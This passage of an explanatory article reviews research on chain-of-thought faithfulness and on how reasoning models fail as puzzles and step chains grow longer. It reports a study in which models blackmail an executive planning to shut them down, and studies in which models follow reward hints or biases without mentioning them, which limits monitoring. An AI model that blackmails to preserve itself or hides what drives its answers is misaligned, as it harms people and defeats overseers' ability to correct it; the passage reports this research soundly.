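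If an edit removes a step, a model can also work it out again, as the forward-chaining program would. A correct answer after the edit is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't need the step.

Paraphrasing the text a model had written so far reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change the researchers made, even though it kept the meaning. The paraphrases removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the change came early, several models then wrote about 60% less. Wording affects accuracy partly because it changes how much the models check their work.

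The researchers also altered one model's solution 30% of the way through and had another model finish it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, passed the five-out-of-eight test on 65% of problems when it continued its own text and 67% when it continued text from the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B passed on 97% of problems even when it continued the small model's text. The finishing model's ability mattered far more than the quality of the text it continued. But the experiment used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models could often recover without help from the earlier text.

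### Resampling from a single sentence

Another drawback of editing is that the model might never have written the new text itself. Researchers can avoid this by returning to a point in the chain of thought and letting the model continue in different ways.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each written sentence affected the final answer of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. The more the final answers differed between the two sets, the more important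 they judged the sentence to be.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model's chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits. The model then noticed that this contradicted its first answer, checked its arithmetic, and worked out that it had wrongly counted the leading zero.

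Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. The plan largely determined which calculations the model would do. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will probably do the same calculation even if researchers remove the sentence containing it and let the model try again. The calculations still supplied the result, and they had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.

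A model may also reintroduce an idea later in the text after researchers remove it. In the follow-up paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. They tested four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their chains of thought included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

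Removing statements like that one, which looks like a motive, had almost no effect on how the models responded. They were also the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. So a model's stated reason for an action can have little to do with why it acted, even when other parts of its text do affect what it does.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a sentence that might discourage the blackmail, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences written by people or taken from another chain of thought usually had little effect. Sentences the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert outside text may therefore underestimate how much a model's own text matters, at least in decisions of this kind.

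### Solving mazes with the wrong steps

Even when written steps improve a model's accuracy, their meaning may not be the reason. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell it considers by adding the number of steps taken from the start and an estimate of the distance left, which here is the number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal. A cell that is three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, scores 3 + (4 + 2) = 9. A* explores the cell with the lowest score next. Its trace lists every cell it considers or explores, so a program can replay the trace and reject it if any step is illegal, such as entering a wall.

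The researchers trained one model on only mazes and their solutions. They trained a second to write the correct A* trace before each solution. For a third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with a different maze's trace, followed by the correct path for the maze itself. Each model trained on 500,000 examples.

| Training data | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, unfamiliar cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct solutions, same type of maze |
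|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | No traces |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes and correct solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The model trained on wrong traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces, although it never wrote a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions widened the gap. On the familiar type of maze, the wrong-trace model then reached 99.5% accuracy and the correct-trace model 89.6%. In another pair of models, trained on less regular mazes, reinforcement learning raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

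Valmeekam and colleagues also tried shuffling only some of the traces. On a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first but rose again as the shuffled share approached 100%. They concluded that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests the same and adds that this should not be surprising, because most such training rewards only the final answer.

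A single illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace could still contain useful information about its maze. The results show that a model doesn't need to carry out the search it appears to describe, but they don't show whether anything in the trace helps it find the path.

### Calculating with dots

If the meaning of the words is unnecessary, meaningless tokens might work too. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with 34 million weights on lists of multi-digit items. The model had to decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, for example, the last three items work because their first digits add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1) and so do their second digits (5 + 2 + 3).

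With 12 items of three digits each, the network was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing. It was right every time when there was a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position to calculate at. The network can add one pair of items at one dot while adding another pair at a second dot, and a later layer can check whether a third item completes either sum.

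Training a network to use the dots was difficult. Training on dots alone failed. Training worked when half the examples had written steps that listed the sum of each pair, since those sums don't depend on each other. When the steps instead built on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does, the network made little use of the dots.

Dots also have a theoretical limit. They add positions but no layers, and unlike written results, they don't pass anything back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays within TC0, so dots probably can't help it track five cups through a long series of swaps.

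Large models can now make some use of filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that adding dots or a counting sequence after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step problem about the positions of letters. On a task that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting raised that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. The same tokens didn't help when they came before the question. These modest gains show that a large model can do useful computation that its text does not describe.

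### What small models can show

The maze and dot experiments use networks that are far smaller than a commercial language model and are trained for a single task. They are useful because researchers control all the training data and can check every step with a program. Researchers can do neither with a large model that writes pages of ordinary English and was trained on data that outsiders cannot inspect.

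Such experiments show that a transformer can become much more accurate by writing irrelevant traces, so better accuracy alone can't prove that a large model uses its written steps the way a reader would understand them. But the experiments can't show how often this happens in large models, which learn from text where the steps usually do explain the conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze training with Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, and got largely similar results. They acknowledge that the model's unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

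### Hints that models don't mention

Claude had already answered when it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might be more reliable. To test this, researchers can add a hint to a question and, when a model follows the hint, check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic did this in April 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It used six kinds of hint:

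- A professor's opinion about the answer
- An earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- A visual mark beside the correct options in worked examples
- The answer in the question's metadata
- The answer in code that appears to grade the response
- A message saying that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

The researchers asked each question with and without the hint, and looked at cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

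More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. The researchers also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

A model may leave a hint out of its written reasoning even if it didn't make up that reasoning after settling on an answer. Macar and colleagues studied 40 questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a DeepSeek reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without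 the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

As Macar and colleagues copied more of the reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one, the model chose the hinted answer more often, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. So the hint had influenced many small choices in the text, such as which fact to recall, an effect they call "nudged reasoning". The model also used the word "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. In these cases, the text does affect the answer, and each sentence may be a real step towards it, but a reader cannot tell why the steps favour that answer.

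They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested their ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention such a bias in their chains of thought, but differences in the kinds of sentence Qwen3-8B wrote could statistically account for, on average, 77.5% of the gap between its decisions about Black women and white men. This figure is only a rough estimate, because the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs and this part of the study measured a correlation.

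Such hidden influences limit monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Macar and colleagues point out that an observer may not find any individual lie in nudged reasoning, because the nudge slightly skews the whole process.

### Are harder problems different?

Tests that use hints or easy exam questions may be unfair, because the model can answer without writing anything. A hard problem may need more sequential steps than one forward pass can carry out, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Macar and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to expect a chain of thought to match the model's internal reasoning more closely on complex problems.

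When Lanham and colleagues asked models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, writing out the steps changed the answer more often on harder sums and less often in larger models, which could do more without writing. On seven of their eight multiple-choice tests, writing a chain of thought also changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of a 175-billion-weight model. How hard a question is therefore depends on the model, so a later model may not need written steps for a question that today's model can't answer without them.

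But using the text more doesn't make it more accurate as a description. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a separate model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes that needed shorter or longer searches:

| Length of the correct A* trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
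| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the hardest mazes, almost half of the correct solutions came after an invalid trace. The model may still have used those traces, since a flawed search can lead to the right path. These mazes also needed longer traces than any in its training, so the decline may be due to the unfamiliar length as well as the difficulty.

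In Anthropic's hint experiment, both reasoning models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a hint removes the difficulty. A model that copies the professor's answer from the hint doesn't have to solve the science problem, so it doesn't need to write down the steps. The result shows that a model may not do the hard work even when the question is hard, but it doesn't show that a model could do that work without writing it out.

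The argument is strongest for problems like the five cups, where each step needs the result of the one before and dots can't replace the written results. Even for these problems, it covers only the calculations that a model can't do internally. A model tracking the cups through a long series of swaps would have to record their order in some form, though not necessarily one that a reader would understand. It wouldn't need to write down a professor's opinion, because an opinion can influence it without a long calculation.

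There is less evidence about hard problems that models get wrong, because researchers usually measure faithfulness only on correct answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task.

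## What happens when problems get harder?

A program that follows exact rules solves a large puzzle as reliably as a small one, although it may need more time. Reasoning models usually become less accurate as a puzzle grows, and sometimes they go from almost always right to always wrong after only a few increases in size. The best-known study of this is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Apple researchers published in June and revised in November. Its critics accept that the models failed but disagree about why.

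### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the dispute concerns one puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the left peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the right peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves (disk 1 is the smallest, and each stack reads from bottom to top):

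| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1 | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7 | | | 3 2 1 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move every other disk off the largest one before moving it, then stack them back on top. If n − 1 disks take M moves, n disks take 2M + 1, which gives a total of 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but doesn't make any single move harder to choose. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

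This doubling affects how a graph of the results looks. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and never repairs a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% step accuracy | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

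A small, constant rate of error can therefore look like a sudden collapse when researchers plot accuracy against the number of disks.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles because scores on mathematics competitions are hard to interpret. People did better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older problems in training. Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move.

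| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves | Size by which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
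| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it fail. With 25 attempts, chance can easily shift a middling score by 10 percentage points, but it can't explain a drop from near-perfect accuracy to zero.

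On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, however many tokens they used.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more, then began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were still well below the token limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as evidence of a basic limit on how these models scale their effort.

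They also extracted every complete solution that Claude considered in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before finding the correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, so in principle the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the moves rather than working out what to do. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, which leaves the search to the model.

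### Thirty-one moves and eleven moves

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and usually made its first illegal move around the fourth crossing. So the number of moves cannot be the only thing that makes a puzzle hard.

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With three actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds two people, nine crossings would be enough if every return trip carried only one person, but the rule makes this impossible. Halfway through the shortest solution, two people have to row back together, a move that a solver who always tries to get as many people across as possible will miss.

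Shojaee and colleagues instead suspect that the models had less chance to learn River Crossing because the web contains fewer worked examples of it. This is plausible, but they could not check it because the models' developers do not publish their training data. They also point out that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possible sequences of moves than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, but this comparison counts sequences that a player who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi would never need to consider.

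### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment from the same month, argued that the failures came from the design of the experiments. It makes three main objections.

One explanation for the collapse is that long solutions run into limits on output. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. This can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit. In an example from social media, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

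In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reply that the models usually make an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 with eight disks and move 100 with ten. This is a strong reply, because shortening the answer would not by itself explain an illegal move that early.

Some critics blamed random token choice instead. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always picked the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles before collapsing at nine. This makes random choice an unlikely cause, but a model can also make occasional mistakes without it.

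The objection about River Crossing is correct. A boat for three people can carry at most five pairs across without breaking the rule, but the original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

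Lawsen also objects that models can solve much larger puzzles if they don't have to list the moves. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks (32,767 moves), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always wrote a correct one. Lawsen calls these tests preliminary and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to using software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. But their experiment with the supplied algorithm suggests that the main problem was not a lack of knowledge of the method. Both results are consistent with a model that can plan a solution but cannot reliably execute it. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether careful execution is part of reasoning.

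Lawsen's comment is right that the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, although Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls it an error-ridden joke that an AI wrote. Lawsen does credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the comment corrects a mistake in its earlier estimate of token use.

Marcus also says that a study from Tufts University vindicates the Apple researchers. The study tested models that control robots on a version of the Tower of Hanoi that uses blocks. The best model succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and none succeeded with four. A hybrid system that included a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four. The results support Marcus's case for hybrids in robotics, but a robot model that usually fails at a seven-move puzzle has different problems from a language model that fails at one requiring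 255 moves.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). To remove the limit on output, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. They ran 10 trials at each size from three to ten disks.

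The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. As in the original study, it wrote less per request once the puzzle was beyond its ability. In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They began to struggle at four disks, and mostly made legal moves that went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that limits on output cannot fully explain the failures. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't remove the effect of solution length. Eight disks still need at least 255 correct moves, and a mistake in any request makes the whole attempt fail. A small, constant error rate would produce much the same result.

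The results for River Crossing were very different when the test included only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with puzzles that use a two-person boat, which are solvable only with three pairs or fewer. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The puzzle with 100 pairs is easier than it looks, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can row back without breaking the rule. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has no such simple pattern and very few valid solutions.

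### Steps, search and unfamiliarity

These results show that a problem can be harder in at least three ways. It may need more steps, require more search to find the right steps, or be less similar to the model's training data. Making a puzzle larger often changes more than one of these.

The number of steps seems to explain much of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels, so a memorised list of moves would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, and the curve matched a formula for small random errors that accumulate.

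But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. If every move had the same chance of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's chance of error was at most 8% on any move, even with 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time with 15 checkers of each colour, as did o4-mini with 12 or more. Different models had trouble with different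 moves, so the difficulty does not come only from the puzzle.

Search means trying possibilities until one works. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search if the player knows the rule. River Crossing with three pairs has only 128 possible arrangements of the people and the boat, and many are unsafe. A program can check them all almost instantly, but a model has to use its chain of thought to keep track of the ones it has tried.

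Unfamiliarity is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can invent new puzzles or change the labels on old ones, but they rarely know which similar problems a model has seen. A famous puzzle becomes a worse test over time, because later models may have trained on discussions of it.

### Logic grids and satisfiability

Logic puzzles make it easier to study search because researchers can calculate how many possible answers there are. In a logic-grid puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and each has a different job, pet, favourite drink and so on. Together, clues such as "the teacher lives next to the person with the cat" leave only one arrangement. With N houses and M kinds of attribute, there are (N!)ᴹ arrangements before the solver uses any clues, where N! means N × (N − 1) × ... × 1. Three houses and four attributes give 1,296 arrangements, while six houses and six attributes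 give about 10¹⁷.

*ZebraLogic* (2025) tested language models on such puzzles and grouped the results by the number of possible arrangements. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model in the test, had the following accuracy:

| Size of puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medium | 22.5% |
| Large | 1.5% |
| Extra large | 0.0% |

Models weaker than GPT-4o mini solved fewer than 5% of the medium puzzles. Larger models did not necessarily do better when there were many possible arrangements. The models in these comparisons are now old, and Llama-3.1-405B is not a reasoning model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The puzzles also do not completely separate search from deduction, since a larger grid usually takes more steps of deduction.

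Satisfiability problems make it easier to tell the effect of search from the effect of size. In the version called 3-SAT, each clause is an "or" of three statements or their negations, such as "A or B or not C". The solver has to find an assignment of true and false that makes every clause true, or prove that none exists. With 20 letters, there are about a million possible assignments. A solver may have to guess that A is true, follow the consequences and go back if the guess fails. Nobody knows a method that is quick for every 3-SAT problem. The road authority's rules were much easier, because forward chaining never has to guess.

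*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) uses random 3-SAT problems, whose difficulty is known to depend on the number of clauses per letter. When there are few, many assignments work and a solver soon finds one, but when there are many, contradictions appear quickly. The hardest problems lie in between, at about 4.267 clauses per letter (about 427 clauses for 100 letters), where a random problem is equally likely to have a solution or not. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) describes the same threshold and adds that randomly generated formulas avoid biases from any particular subject.

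A problem with 600 clauses can therefore be easier than one with 427. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to their River Crossing results, where the hardest puzzles were also in the middle of the range. If a model's errors came only from problem length, they should not peak in the middle.

### How newer models do

Models have improved on these puzzles since the Apple study, but the evidence is uneven. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models from 2025 on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview over 70%. Average accuracy fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty.

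Which model did best depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. It also got further than the others at Checker Jumping. On the Tower of Hanoi, performance dropped sharply at the fourth level, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got past it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro were the most reliable on River Crossing.

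Utsho and colleagues argue that an abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching, because real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. The table of disks and moves shows why this does not follow for the Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues also report their results by level, which makes them hard to compare with Apple's results by number of disks.

Scores on two of their other puzzles can be misleading. All six models solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube, and DeepSeek V3.2 also solved the sixth. But the prompt includes the turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it without any search by undoing those turns in reverse order. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved the easiest level of Sudoku, and no model solved a harder one. The checking program rejects any answer in the wrong format, so some of these failures may come from trouble writing out an 81-character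 grid.

Several of the failures from 2025 no longer mark a limit for language models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the smaller River Crossing puzzles that the models in the Apple study could not. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, while the models in the Apple study collapsed at about 24 moves. However, o4-mini had more help. The prompt supplied the strategy, the model was asked for one move at a time, and when its answers disagreed, the system compared several predictions that looked a few moves ahead. Splitting the task into single moves in a similar way allowed the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to complete a task as long as a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

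A single model working without such help can still fail at long exact calculations. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a new kind of logic problem. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each true when three particular bits are all 1. Every example switches some terms on and others off, and its label shows whether the number of true active terms is odd or even. The model sees all the earlier terms and 32 examples, and has to find the next term.

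There are always 220 possible answers, so the search does not grow. But the model has to work out how every earlier active term affects each example, and one mistake reverses that example's result. With 255 earlier terms, about half of them active each time, the model has to make roughly 4,000 small checks.

| Earlier terms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
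| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The scores at 255 are about what guessing would produce, although both models were nearly perfect when they could write and run code. Ten attempts at the shortest length are too few to compare the models precisely there, but the collapse at longer lengths is clear. The formulas are random, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the collapse, because the smallest problems were just as new to them.

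Models have meanwhile made progress on mathematics that is hard in a different way. Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim, from September 2026, to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. They take such results as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data. OpenAI's earlier proof about the unit distance problem also suggests this. A model can try many approaches to a research problem and abandon those that fail, and a proof can be short even when it is hard to find. The hidden-formula task has a simple method, but the model must apply it correctly thousands of times.

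## What happens when the chain of steps gets longer?

A language model that carries out almost every step correctly will still usually make a mistake somewhere in a long enough chain. How long a chain it can manage depends on how accurate each step is, whether one mistake leads to others, and whether mistakes get corrected.

### Two readings of one formula

Recall that a model with step accuracy p has a chance of pᵗ of completing t steps, provided that its mistakes are independent and it never repairs them. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

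H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50% and a step accuracy of 99%, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

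People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes each token based on the ones before it). On this view, even a small chance of error at each step makes failure almost certain over a long chain. A 99% chance of getting through 69 steps requires about 99.985% accuracy at each step.

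Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula also magnifies small improvements. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Each doubling of the horizon also requires a smaller improvement than the last. A horizon of 64 steps requires a step accuracy of 98.9%, while 128 steps require 99.5% and 256 steps 99.7%. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

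Both conclusions follow from the formula. Which one matters more depends on how far step accuracy can rise, which the formula does not determine.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Someone booking a flight might plan to check each option's times, baggage allowance and reviews and then compare prices, but still choose the wrong flight by misreading a price. The researchers argue that people have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason, notably in the Apple puzzle study.

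One experiment tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of several common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "chair" is 12, "river" is −40 and "stone" is 75, the correct answers over three turns are 12, −28 and 47.

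The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had to answer immediately. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step, that chance would reach 50% at 15 turns, but in this experiment the models became less accurate as they went on.

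### Errors that cause more errors

Accuracy fell from turn to turn even though the scoring didn't count earlier mistakes again. A wrong total makes every later total wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues checked only whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly. A model that wrote 13 instead of 12 and then added −40 to get −27 would get credit for the second turn.

Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But when the history contained more errors,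 these large models also became less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and a list with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. A forward-chaining program can also draw a false conclusion from a false statement in its collection, but it still applies the next rule correctly.

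Thinking before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from previous turns, so they started each turn fresh, and their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models that did not think, which suggests that a fresh start accounts for some of the benefit. Asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

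The formula therefore overestimates accuracy for a model whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and underestimates it for a model that corrects its mistakes.

### Thousands of steps in one turn

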